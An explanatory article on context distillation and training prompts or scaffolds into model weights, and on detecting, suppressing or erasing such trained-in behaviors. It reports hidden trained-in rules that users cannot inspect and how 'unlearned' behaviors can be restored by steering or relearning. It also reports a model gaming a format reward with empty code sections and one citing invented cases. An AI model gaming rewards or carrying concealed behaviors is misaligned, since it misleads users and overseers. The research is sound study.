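# Finding and removing behaviors after prompts and scaffolds are trained into a model's weights

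## What does it mean to train a prompt or a scaffold into a model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text (a token) is, picks one, adds it and repeats. People direct such a program in two broad ways, by writing instructions into the text it receives or by training it further, which changes the program itself. Since about 2021, researchers have also taken behaviors that a model shows because of written instructions and trained the model until it shows them without the instructions. Such an internalized behavior no longer depends on text that someone could read or delete, so finding and removing it become technical problems.

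### One instruction in three places

A developer can put an instruction such as "end every answer with a question" in a system prompt, the text placed before a conversation that tells the model how to behave. Anyone who can open the prompt can read the instruction. The model processes the prompt again in every conversation, so if someone deletes the instruction, the next conversation runs without it.

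Instead of changing the prompt, the developer can also write a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory, checks and routing between steps (papers from 2026 often call it a harness). A few lines of code would check whether each draft ends with a question mark and, if it doesn't, send it back to the model with a request for a closing question. Someone reading the code can still learn the rule if they know where to look.

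The developer can also train the model until its answers end with questions even when the prompt is empty and no code checks them. The rule is then stored in some form in the model's billions of unlabelled weights, and a person discovers it by noticing the habit while using the model. That takes a few minutes when the habit is this conspicuous, but it might take much longer if the habit appears only in answers about one company's products.

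### The parts of a model that matter here

A model's weights are the numbers that training changes and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

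Activations are the numbers a model computes from a particular text using its weights. Each layer computes a vector for every input token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. Activations exist only while the model runs. The last layer turns them into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. If the logit for "?" rises, a question mark becomes more likely.

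A LoRA adapter is a small set of weight changes that a developer trains separately from the original weights. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + αBA, where α is a scaling number and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have about 65,000 in total. The developer can store the adapter in a separate file and remove it later, or merge it permanently into W.

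Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. A steering vector v is a direction in activation space associated with a behavior. A common way to compute it is to average the activations from texts that show the behavior and subtract the average from texts that do not. While the model runs, a program replaces an activation h with h + a·v. The behavior gets stronger if a is positive and weaker if a is negative, and the effect ends when the program stops making this replacement.

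### Context distillation

The standard way to move an instruction into a model's weights is context distillation, which trains a "student" model without a given text in its input to imitate a "teacher" model that has the text. The two often start as identical copies and differ only in their input.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. It improved the model's behavior but left room for only about 1,500 of the 8,192 tokens the model could take in at once.

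Why not simply fine-tune the model on the prompt? Askell and colleagues answer with a counting example. Give a model the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt, and it expects 64 next. Fine-tune it on the same list, and it comes to expect texts that look like the list, so it does not open with 64. In the same way, fine-tuning on the sentence "end every answer with a question" mainly makes the model likelier to write that sentence. What the developer wants to copy is the effect of the sentence on everything else. So Askell and colleagues minimized

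L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the student with weights θ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), measures how far the probabilities Q are from the probabilities P. It is zero when they are equal, and swapping P and Q can change its value.

Askell and colleagues ran their largest model, with 52 billion weights, on web text and questions from the Stack Exchange forums, placing the prompt before each text. At each position, they stored the 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. They then fine-tuned models to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt. On many tests, the fine-tuned models did about as well as prompted models. Paid raters who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as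 weak evidence that something was lost.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, made the method more general. The developer supplies raw task inputs, a teacher template that adds detailed instructions to each input, a student template with much less instruction, and a rule for extracting the final answer from the teacher's output. The teacher may reason step by step before it answers. The student has to produce the answer directly, so the reasoning is trained into the weights along with the instructions. Snell and colleagues compare this to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes automatic.

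The student was tested on ten language tasks, scored by word overlap with reference answers. Before distillation it scored 9.0, because its input had no instructions identifying the task. Distillation raised its score to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, which was given the instructions. The student therefore closed about three quarters of the gap while using 11.1 times fewer input tokens.

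Both methods train the student on text that it did not write: corpus text in one case, the teacher's answers in the other. In use, though, a model continues its own text, and one odd sentence can take it somewhere the training examples never went. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write first. The student answers a query x without the context. The teacher then receives the context, the query and the student's own answer y, and computes at each token what it would have written next. Training minimizes

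L(θ) = average over y of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | C, x, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. "On-policy" refers to the source of the text, which is the current student. In the toy case, the student writes a plain answer and is about to stop. At that point the teacher, with the instruction in its input, gives a high probability to one more sentence, a question, and the update moves the student that way.

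The student now also stands first inside the KL. To see what the order does, shrink the whole answer to a single event, ending with a question or not. Say the teacher does it with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.2. Then:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats

KL(student ‖ teacher) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Both values reach zero only when the student also gets to 0.9, and the choice between them hardly matters at these numbers. It matters more for a student that almost never ends with a question. At a probability of 0.001, the first quantity is about 5.9 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. The second is about 2.3 and cannot exceed ln 10, which is 2.303. Minimizing the first trains the student to give probability to everything the teacher might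 do, and a small student may be able to do that only by giving each output a small probability. Minimizing the second mostly penalizes the student for doing what the teacher would not.

The drawback, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, is that when training scores only the token the student sampled, a better token to which the student gives almost no probability receives little direct correction. Ye and colleagues compare more than one token, but only the ones the student rates most likely (256 in their math and game experiments). A behavior foreign to the student may therefore be slow to appear with this kind of training.

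Their results are still good. A small Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 59.4% on medical exam questions without a system prompt and 66.4% with one written for them. With no prompt, it scored 71.0% after the older form of context distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy form. The students probably beat the prompted model because they also practised on medical training questions that it never got, which is how Ye and colleagues explain the same effect in math and games. The 76.3% therefore shows that the training helped, but it doesn't measure how faithfully the student copied the prompt.

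The formula constrains the student only when the context is absent. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave trained students their old context back, and accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, often because the context turned correct answers into wrong ones. Having an instruction in the weights is evidently not the same as having it in the prompt, even when the outputs agree.

### Why developers do it

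Developers train prompts and scaffolds into models mostly to save money and time. A model has to process its system prompt for every user, and Snell and colleagues note that instructions and written-out reasoning can be more than ten times as long as the task itself. Training also costs money, but a developer pays for it only once per prompt, and the price is falling. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that takes a document and produces a matching LoRA adapter in under a second.

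Another reason to train a prompt into a model is secrecy. Wang and colleagues mention that a prompt kept in the input may expose sensitive instructions to users. A trained-in instruction cannot leak as text. The behavior is also part of the weights, so customers still get it when they write their own system prompt or use none. This is attractive for safety rules, and Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", but it is just as attractive to someone with a rule that users would object to.

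Developers have also begun to train scaffolds into models. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) distilled a two-step planning program into the model it had been wrapped around. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) applied the idea to image generators.

### Finding, switching off, erasing

Suppose a model ends its answers with questions, and its owner wants this to stop. She first has to notice the behavior, which is easy for closing questions but may be hard for something rarer. She can then try to suppress the behavior or erase it. Suppression stops the behavior from appearing but leaves the mechanism that produces it in place. Erasure removes that mechanism, so relearning the behavior takes as long as learning it for the first time.

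Suppression can act on the input, the hidden state (the activations) or the output logits, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models forget. For the toy habit, these would be a prompt that forbids closing questions, a steering vector with a negative coefficient *a*, and a lower score for the question mark. None of these changes the weights. Changing the weights does not guarantee erasure either, since fine-tuning can teach a model to hold back a behavior it could still produce.

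Researchers have often used "unlearning" for all of this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removing the influence of data on a model's weights from suppressing what appears in its outputs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for producing a model that nobody can tell apart from one trained on the original data without a precisely listed part of it. They rightly complain that many tests count a refusal to answer as forgetting. Their standard is hard to apply to a request such as "forget harmful behavior", because no list of examples defines it. It is easier to apply to an internalized prompt, because the developer knows which training run put the behavior in. If that run came last, the copy saved just before it is the model to match.

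Matching the outputs of that copy is still not enough. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took models that had a certain skill and trained them until their outputs were almost identical to those of a model that had never learned it. The trained models still relearned the skill much faster than that model learned it. A relearning test therefore retrains a model briefly on the removed behavior and measures how fast it returns, compared with a model that never had it. Lee and colleagues retrained models for 500 steps at several learning rates (the size of each weight change) and counted the fastest recovery, since an attacker would choose that one. If the owner's cleaned model returns to ending 90% of its answers with questions after 20 steps, and the comparison model needs 200, the habit was only suppressed. If both need about 200, the test gives no sign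 that any of the habit was left.

This test depends mostly on the comparison model. If a model learned the unwanted skill during its original training, no earlier copy without that skill exists. In this case, Lee and colleagues trained their comparison models from scratch without the unwanted material.

Relearning speed alone is weak evidence, because some things are quick to teach to any model. In experiments on image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that resistance to relearning differed sharply between datasets. By steering the activations of image classifiers, Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, could largely restore a "forgotten" class even in models that had been retrained from a pretrained checkpoint and that other researchers would accept as the clean reference. The pretrained checkpoint already contained the general features before the class was taught.

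The toy habit has the same difficulty, because any model that can follow the instruction "end every answer with a question" in its prompt already has the ability, and only damaging the model would remove it. Erasure can only mean that the model no longer tends to end answers with a question when it isn't prompted to. Because this habit is so easy to teach, the comparison model may also learn it in a few steps. The two curves would then be close together, and the test would hardly distinguish suppression from erasure.

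## How much of the instruction or scaffold ends up in the weights?

Ending answers with a question is a single rule, but working prompts and scaffolds contain dozens of rules, some of them for situations that rarely come up. The student is trained only on examples of how a model behaved under these rules, without the rules themselves. It learns the habits that run through the examples, including ones nobody wrote down, but not the rules that made no difference in them.

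Suppose the prompt reads "end every answer with a question, unless the user is upset", but none of the users in the training conversations are upset. The student will probably learn to end every answer with a question, even when the user is upset. If the teacher happened to open most of its answers with "Great", the student will learn that too.

### A flowchart compiled into a small model

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) starts from flowcharts of procedures that a company might give to a customer service agent. Each node is one turn of the conversation, with a template for what to say, and arrows lead to the possible next turns. The flowcharts for booking a trip and fixing Zoom problems each had 14 nodes, and the one for handling an insurance claim had 55.

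A program then picked some details about the customer and a path through the flowchart. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model from Anthropic, wrote the conversation turn by turn from the templates on that path. The conversations contained only dialogue, with no mention of nodes or rules. Dennis and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of small Qwen models on these conversations (3 billion weights for travel, 8 billion for the other two procedures). They deployed the fine-tuned models with a system prompt such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant" and no flowchart.

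The insurance flowchart has 2,381 routes from start to finish, not counting loops, and the model was trained on 2,700 conversations. That is little more than one conversation per route, so many routes probably appeared in the training data once or not at all.

For comparison, Dennis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the whole flowchart in its system prompt. Another copy of Claude then scored 200 conversations per system from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether the agent completed the procedure and how natural it sounded. The 8-billion-weight models reached 87–98% of the large model's scores. The smaller travel model reached only about 82% on naturalness and on handling changes of plan. Claude wrote the training data, simulated the customers and scored the results, which could have biased the scores, but when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the scoring, the compiled models reached a similar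 83–99%.

These percentages make the compiled models look somewhat better than they are, because the lowest possible score is 1 and even a useless agent would reach about 20%. Failure rates are less favorable to them. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, measured the large model both with the flowchart in its prompt and with a scaffold that fed it one node at a time. A conversation counts as a failure if it scored 3 or less for completing the procedure.

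| Procedure | Small model, flowchart in the weights | Large model, flowchart in the prompt | Large model, flowchart in a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 5.5% | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 11% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance | 9% | 5% | 17% |

On Zoom support, the compiled model failed in 22 of 200 conversations and Claude with the flowchart in its prompt failed in only one, although their average scores for completing the procedure were 4.50 and 4.92. On travel, the compiled model failed less often. These comparisons vary model size as well as where the procedure is stored, because the compiled models are far smaller than Claude. Only the travel experiment includes a comparison at the same size, in which the compiled model scored 4.11 for completing the procedure and the same small model with a scaffold scored 3.93.

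Training can also put a procedure into the weights without the knowledge a good agent would bring to it. In one published conversation, the compiled travel model suggests planning a trip to Japan around the Gion Festival "in late May/early June", but Kyoto holds the festival in July. The judge gave the conversation full marks for completing the procedure and for naturalness.

A travel conversation cost about 13 cents with the flowchart in Claude's prompt and a tenth of a cent with the compiled model. Across the three procedures, the compiled model cut the cost by a factor of 128 to 462. Most of the saving, a factor of about 65, comes from running a small model on a rented processor that is kept busy instead of paying to use a large model. Not sending the flowchart with every turn cuts the cost by another factor of two to seven, and this saving is larger for longer procedures. Preparing the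 data and training the model cost $50–80, which Dennis and colleagues expect a company to recover within 500 conversations. The company has to retrain the model when the procedure changes, which takes under an hour on eight fast processors or three to four hours on one.

### Habits that nobody wrote down

The compiled agents tended to ask one question at a time. 64% of their turns contained exactly one question, and their travel conversations averaged 22.6 turns, compared with about 16 for the large model. Dennis and colleagues attribute this style to the training conversations rather than to a rule of the procedure, and they rather like it because it may be easier on the customer. The habit does no harm here, but nobody chose it, and a person comparing the agent with its flowchart would find nothing in the flowchart that explains it.

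Zhao and colleagues, who trained a planning scaffold into a model, also did this with a second scaffold, for classifying criminal cases and chemical reactions. For each new problem, the scaffold looked up similar past cases with known answers and asked the model for a draft. It then looked up cases that agreed and disagreed with the draft, and asked for a final answer. After training, the model worked without the scaffold and had no past cases to consult, but it still cited them. GPT-4o checked 40 samples of reasoning per condition and found at least one specific past case offered as evidence in 97.5% of the legal samples and 90% of the chemical ones. For models trained on the same problems without this scaffold, the figure was never above 7.5% by that stage.

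Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the form of the scaffold's reasoning but not the contents of its case collection. If they are right, many of the cited cases are probably invented. The model still improved on the legal test, scoring 55.3% before training, 60.2% with the scaffold attached, and 69.5% after training with the scaffold removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no scaffold, reached 62.4%. On chemistry the trained model rose from 30.1% to 90.8%, but ordinary reinforcement learning reached 90.0%, so very little of that gain came from the scaffold.

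Reinforcement learning can also start from a prompt. The model generates many answers with the prompt in place, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a model with 7 billion weights on math problems. Each copy had a different prompt, which instructed it to reason, plan, write code, recall knowledge or list examples before answering. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the work inside the right tags.

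Four of the five models showed more of the behavior that their own prompt had asked for. The fifth, trained to list examples, used examples less than any of the others but had the best average test score. The model trained to write code often solved the problem in prose and then filled the code section with a comment that no code was needed, which was enough to earn the format reward. A smaller model trained with the planning prompt tagged its answers correctly but scored zero on all three math tests. Training started from the behavior each prompt elicited and reinforced whatever earned reward.

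Taveekitworachai and colleagues say the models internalize these behaviors, but they tested the models with the training prompts still in place. Their experiment therefore shows how a prompt can shape what a model learns, but not how much would remain without the prompt.

### Counting the behaviors that came across

Many scaffolds give a model special tools. A model trained on recordings of such a scaffold learns to call tools that will be missing once the scaffold is gone. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a second model act as the scaffold during training. An AI agent first developed a scaffold for each of three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated phone and web applications, and working out which chemicals would react to give a certain product. These scaffolds contained tools, written advice, stored lessons and code that blocked common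 mistakes.

The student, Qwen3.5-9B, then attempted the training tasks with only a command line. A reviewing agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) checked each response against the scaffold's contents, which the student could not see, before the response took effect. The reviewer let sound responses through and replaced faulty ones with the smallest correction that the student could have made itself. For example, if the student was about to declare a spreadsheet finished, the reviewer could substitute a command to check it. Ye, Lu and colleagues trained the student on the accepted responses, then removed the reviewer and the scaffold.

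Average task success rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the untrained student reached with its scaffolds. The trained student also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task than the untrained student with its scaffolds, which gives companies another reason to train scaffolds into the weights.

The student's score depended heavily on the reviewer. In the chemistry tasks, training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions left the student at its original 12%. Training on solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol produced with the scaffold attached lowered the score to 3%, because the student kept calling the missing tools. A reviewer given the correct answers got 98.6% of the training attempts right, but its student scored only 15%, so the right answers apparently did little to teach the student how to find them. A reviewer given the scaffold's advice but no answers got 59.4% right, and its student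 scored 30%.

Task success alone doesn't show whether the student learned the scaffold's behaviors or succeeded some other way. Ye, Lu and colleagues therefore wrote a detector for each behavior the scaffold was supposed to produce, such as reloading a saved workbook or validating a chemical formula. They ran the untrained student on the test tasks with and without the scaffold. For each behavior, they selected the tasks where it appeared only with the scaffold, and they kept the behavior if there were at least ten such tasks. This left 28 behaviors. A behavior's recovery rate is the share of its selected tasks on which the trained student showed it without the scaffold.

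The average recovery rate was 82.3%. The student always validated its chemical formulas (60 of 60 tasks), but it fetched all pages of a long list in only 21 of 53. Averaging the published counts separately for each kind of task gives the last column here:

| Task | Untrained, no scaffold | Untrained, with scaffold | Trained, no scaffold | Behaviors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% | 85% of 18 |
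| Applications | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 58% of 4 |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 89% of 6 |

Task success is a poor measure of how many of the scaffold's behaviors the student recovered. The student improved most on the applications, where it recovered the smallest share of those behaviors. On chemistry it recovered nearly all of them but still did worse than the scaffold, which had also supplied knowledge about reactions and working software for checking formulas. A developer who looked only at success rates would wrongly conclude that the student had absorbed the application scaffold best.

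The 82.3% is probably slightly too high. The untrained student scores zero only because Ye, Lu and colleagues picked tasks on which it had not shown the behavior. If they ran it again on those tasks, it would likely show some of the behaviors by chance, and that rate would be a fairer baseline. The list also leaves out habits that the student picked up from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the scaffold, because nobody wrote detectors for them.

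Even so, the list is useful because it lets researchers check each behavior separately, whereas most claims about what a model has absorbed rest on an overall score. Someone who later tried to remove the scaffold's influence could rerun the same 28 detectors to see which behaviors were gone.

### Putting the prompt back

If a model has absorbed its prompt, adding the prompt back should change little. Wang and colleagues found that doing so lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 set-ups, a drop they call context-induced degradation. In one case, a Llama model with 3 billion weights answered 74.8% of medical exam questions correctly after on-policy context distillation, but 65.3% when its old prompt was restored. Before distillation, the model had scored 73.2% with that prompt, so training had made it worse at using the text it had learned from.

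Wang and colleagues also measure harm, the share of correct answers that become wrong when the prompt is put back. Harm was 15.7% in this case, and none of it came from random sampling, because the model always gave its most likely answer. In a small navigation game harm reached 41.2%, but the model chose its moves partly at random, so some of those games might have failed on a second attempt even without the prompt.

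The usual loss constrains the student only when the prompt is absent, but the same weights process inputs with and without it. Each update therefore also changes how the student behaves when it does see the prompt, and nothing in the loss corrects that change. A student that has learned to give the teacher's answers without the prompt hasn't necessarily learned to treat the prompt as redundant when it is present.

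In some of the other set-ups, restoring the prompt still helped. A Qwen model's score on the medical questions rose from 58.9% to 63.8%, which suggests that it had absorbed only part of what the prompt offered. In others, the prompt made little difference, as one would expect if the model had fully absorbed it. A developer who tests the student only without the prompt cannot tell these cases apart.

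This test suits some instructions better than others. "End every answer with a question" should have the same effect whether it is in the weights, the prompt or both. But "Be briefer than you would otherwise be" might reasonably apply twice, once through the weights and once through the prompt, so a model that became even briefer when prompted could still have fully absorbed the instruction.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called No-Context Anchoring, which adds a second term to the usual loss:

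L(θ) = L_distill(θ) + β · KL( student(· | x) ‖ student(· | C, x) )

The first term is ordinary on-policy context distillation. The second compares the student's answers to a query x with and without the prompt C. Training holds the answer without C fixed and adjusts only the answer with C towards it. The weight β was 0.5 in most experiments. A small second term limits how much restoring the prompt can change the probability of any particular outcome, such as a correct answer. The average change is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average divergence over whole answers, so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits it to 10 percentage points.

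Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups, by 7.2 percentage points on average. The Llama model's accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, and its harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. But its accuracy without the prompt barely changed (74.8% before, 74.7% after), which gives little reason to think that more of the prompt had gone into the weights. Anchoring mainly changes how the student responds to the prompt, and a student can satisfy the second term by ignoring the prompt.

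That becomes a drawback when the prompt can still improve performance. In one version of the navigation game, a student trained in the usual way won 73.4% of games without the prompt and 86.5% with it. Anchoring lowered the win rate with the prompt to 70.1% and raised the rate without it by only about one point. Wang and colleagues trained each model once, so the smaller differences in their results may not replicate.

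Scaffolds show the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues reattached the case-lookup scaffold to their trained model, its score fell by 1.1 points on law and 7.2 points on chemistry. In one legal example they examined, the model alone compared several possible charges, whereas the scaffold supplied past cases that mostly pointed to an obvious but wrong charge. On math, reattaching the planning scaffold made almost no difference.

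### How much room a scaffold needs

Some scaffolds call a model many times, record what it has tried, and backtrack when an attempt fails. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked whether a student model the same size as the one inside such a scaffold can learn to work without the scaffold.

Gai and colleagues trained tiny models, with about 680,000 weights, to write correctly nested brackets and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box through a maze. One scaffold scored each step and undid it if the prospects had worsened. Another explored the maze systematically, keeping the two moves that the model rated highest at each point. They then trained student models on full records of the scaffolds' work. Students that started from the original model performed about as well as it did alone, and much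 worse than it did with a scaffold. Students trained from scratch did worse than the original model. More records, longer training and different mixtures of data did not close the gap.

Larger students closed the gap with the scaffolded model and eventually overtook it. With a simpler scaffold, which only deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and let the model try again, a student of the same size matched the scaffolded model on familiar problems, but not fully on unfamiliar ones.

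A model could also do without the scaffold if it wrote out nearly the whole calculation. On 20-step arithmetic problems, a model without a scaffold matched the scaffolded version only once its training covered 19 of the steps, and performance jumped sharply between 18 and 19.

Gai and colleagues also prove that, for one kind of problem, no training can make up for the missing scaffold. The problem is to decide whether any route leads from point s to point t on a map of N points connected by one-way roads. A scaffold can solve this with a model that only determines whether a road runs directly from one given point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, uses the model to check for roads leading out of them, and finishes after at most N² checks. The student gets the whole map at once and has to answer after a short piece of reasoning, whose length can grow only with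 the logarithm of the input's length.

The proof treats the student as a circuit. A transformer (the usual design of language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can compute the majority of their inputs. The student stays within this class even with short reasoning, because a larger circuit of almost the same depth can check every possible piece of reasoning at once. With two symbols and ten steps, there are only 1,024 to check. In general, their number grows as a power of the input length, which keeps the circuit small enough for TC⁰.

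The route problem, however, is among the hardest in a class called NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. If the student could solve the route problem on every map, fixed-depth circuits could solve every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe fixed-depth circuits can't do this, but nobody has proved it, so the impossibility result depends on that belief.

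The theorem rules out only reducing an arbitrary search to a quick answer. It concerns all maps of every size, so a student could still be right about every small map or about most large ones. It also does not cover students that reason at length, as many current models do.

A more realistic experiment showed the same pattern. Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B inside a scaffold that had it generate 64 solutions to a competition math problem, then merge them four at a time until one remained, for a total of 85 calls. The scaffold raised the share of problems the model solved from about 31% to 43.6%. Students of the same size trained on the scaffold's records levelled off near 36%, but a student with 4 billion weights surpassed the scaffolded model.

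In *Harness-Zero*, however, a student of unchanged size could beat its scaffolds because they mostly enforced routines, such as checking a spreadsheet before saving it, and the student could still take many turns to carry them out. Its training also used corrections from a much stronger model. In the math experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the training scaffold's plans were based on a reference solution. Gai and colleagues allowed no such help, so their student had to get everything from its own base model and the search around it.

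*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) argues that LoRA adapters, which train only a small number of weights, cannot hold multi-step procedures. Adapters with ranks from 16 to 128 scored between 2.10 and 2.54 for task completion, about half the score of full fine-tuning, and the largest adapter did worst. Between 95.5% and 99% of conversations still reached an ending, so a casual tester could have missed that the fluent agent wasn't following its procedure.

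That conclusion is too broad. The student in *Harness-Zero* recovered most of its 28 behaviors with a LoRA adapter. In Gai and colleagues' math experiment, raising the adapter's rank gained 2.2 points, and fine-tuning every weight made little difference. The failure may come from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues' training settings or data. The reviewer in *Harness-Zero* kept its corrections close to what the student had already written, so a small change to the weights may have been enough. Whether an adapter is enough affects how easily the behaviors can be removed, because a separate adapter is much easier to take out than full fine-tuning is to undo.

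## Does the trained-in behavior work inside the model as the prompted one did?

The owner of a trained model often has no separate adapter to remove, but she may still have the old prompt. Suppose that prompt reads "end every answer with a question". She can run the original model with and without it and record the direction in which the instruction moves the activations. If the trained model produces its questions through the same direction, she could detect the habit by measuring activations along that direction, and perhaps suppress it by subtracting the direction. If the trained model produces the questions another way, the same measurement might show nothing unusual, and she would wrongly conclude that the model had no such habit.

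A behavior trained in by context distillation may or may not work inside the model as the prompted one did, because the training loss compares only the output probabilities of teacher and student. Two models can produce the same probabilities through different internal computations.

### A prompt as a temporary change to the weights

A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from earlier tokens into a vector for the current token. A small network then multiplies that vector by a weight matrix W and processes the result. The prompt affects this network only through that vector. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Learning without training* to prove that a block gives the same output if the prompt is removed and W is changed slightly to compensate.

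Let a be the attention output for some token without the prompt, and a + δ the output with it. The changed matrix has to satisfy (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), which means that ΔW·a = Wδ. Many matrices do this. The one with the smallest entries, measured by the sum of their squares, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This matrix has rank one, so it resembles the smallest possible LoRA adapter. But the formula contains a, which differs from token to token, so each token needs its own ΔW. The model never computes these matrices, which describe a different calculation that would give the same result.

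If W is the identity matrix, a = (3, 4) and δ = (1, 0), then ‖a‖² is 25 and ΔW has the rows (0.12, 0.16) and (0, 0). Multiplying the first row by a gives 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1, which is the shift the prompt caused. Multiplying it by another token's vector, b = (4, −3), gives 0.12 × 4 − 0.16 × 3 = 0, so ΔW has no effect on b. If the prompt also moves b by (1, 0), reproducing that shift requires a different matrix, with the rows (0.16, −0.12) and (0, 0).

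The sum of the two matrices has rows (0.28, 0.04) and (0, 0), and it works for both a and b. But it moves the vector (7, 1) by (2, 0), twice as far as it should if the prompt moves every vector by (1, 0). A developer could fix this case without a matrix by adding the constant (1, 0) to every vector, but that wouldn't work if the prompt moved one token by (1, 0), another by (0, 2) and a third not at all. Real prompts behave like this, because how strongly the prompt affects a token depends nonlinearly on the token itself. Dherin and colleagues therefore conclude that, in general, no single fixed change to the weights can copy a prompt exactly for all inputs.

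They checked their formulas on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the two calculations agreed to within about a millionth. They also compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning on the prompt's examples, and the two pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence, from a very simple task, that training does what a prompt does. The equivalence itself is weaker evidence than it looks because it holds for any prompt and even for a model with random weights, so we can't use it to predict which change training will find.

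Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best fixed approximation. They ran a model with and without an instruction on a set of examples, recorded the difference δ for each token in each layer, and fitted one vector and one matrix per layer to these differences. The best single vector is simply their average:

δ̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

Researchers usually compute steering vectors this way too, a method they had adopted because it worked. The derivation explains why it works when a prompt moves all tokens in roughly the same way. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows a related result: in a single attention layer, under certain conditions, changing the vector of one existing token has the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

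The best matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each example, so an instruction whose effect varies a lot between inputs may need a high-rank matrix. This could be one reason LoRA adapters did badly on multi-step procedures in Dennis and colleagues' experiments.

Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3, a small Google model with a billion weights. The accuracies were:

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the weights |
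|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Look up 32 invented word pairs | 100% | 91% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

Sums needed only ten examples. The patched model also rewrote abusive comments politely about as often as the prompted model, although its versions were less similar in meaning to the reference rewrites. Mazzawi and colleagues call the translation and capital results "highly comparable" to prompting, but this is hard to accept for capitals, where accuracy fell by 31 points. The reason for this drop is unclear, since the model already has these facts and the instruction only selects which one to give. Accuracy on the invented word pairs also dropped sharply when the questions were worded differently from the examples.

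Mazzawi and colleagues built a weight change that works much as a prompt did, at least for short, uniform instructions, but they did so by copying the prompted model's activations. Ordinary training only imitates or rewards outputs, so whether it makes the model work the same way inside has to be tested.

### Directions that come from prompts

The most direct way to find out is to take a direction from a prompt and look for it in a trained model. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a standard recipe for extracting such a direction in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Persona Matters* (2026) follows this recipe, starting with two sets of system prompts for a trait such as flattery, one encouraging the trait and the other its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both sets, and a second model scores the answers. The researchers keep only answers that are coherent and clearly show what their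 prompt asked for. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of answers, measured at a layer about halfway through the model.

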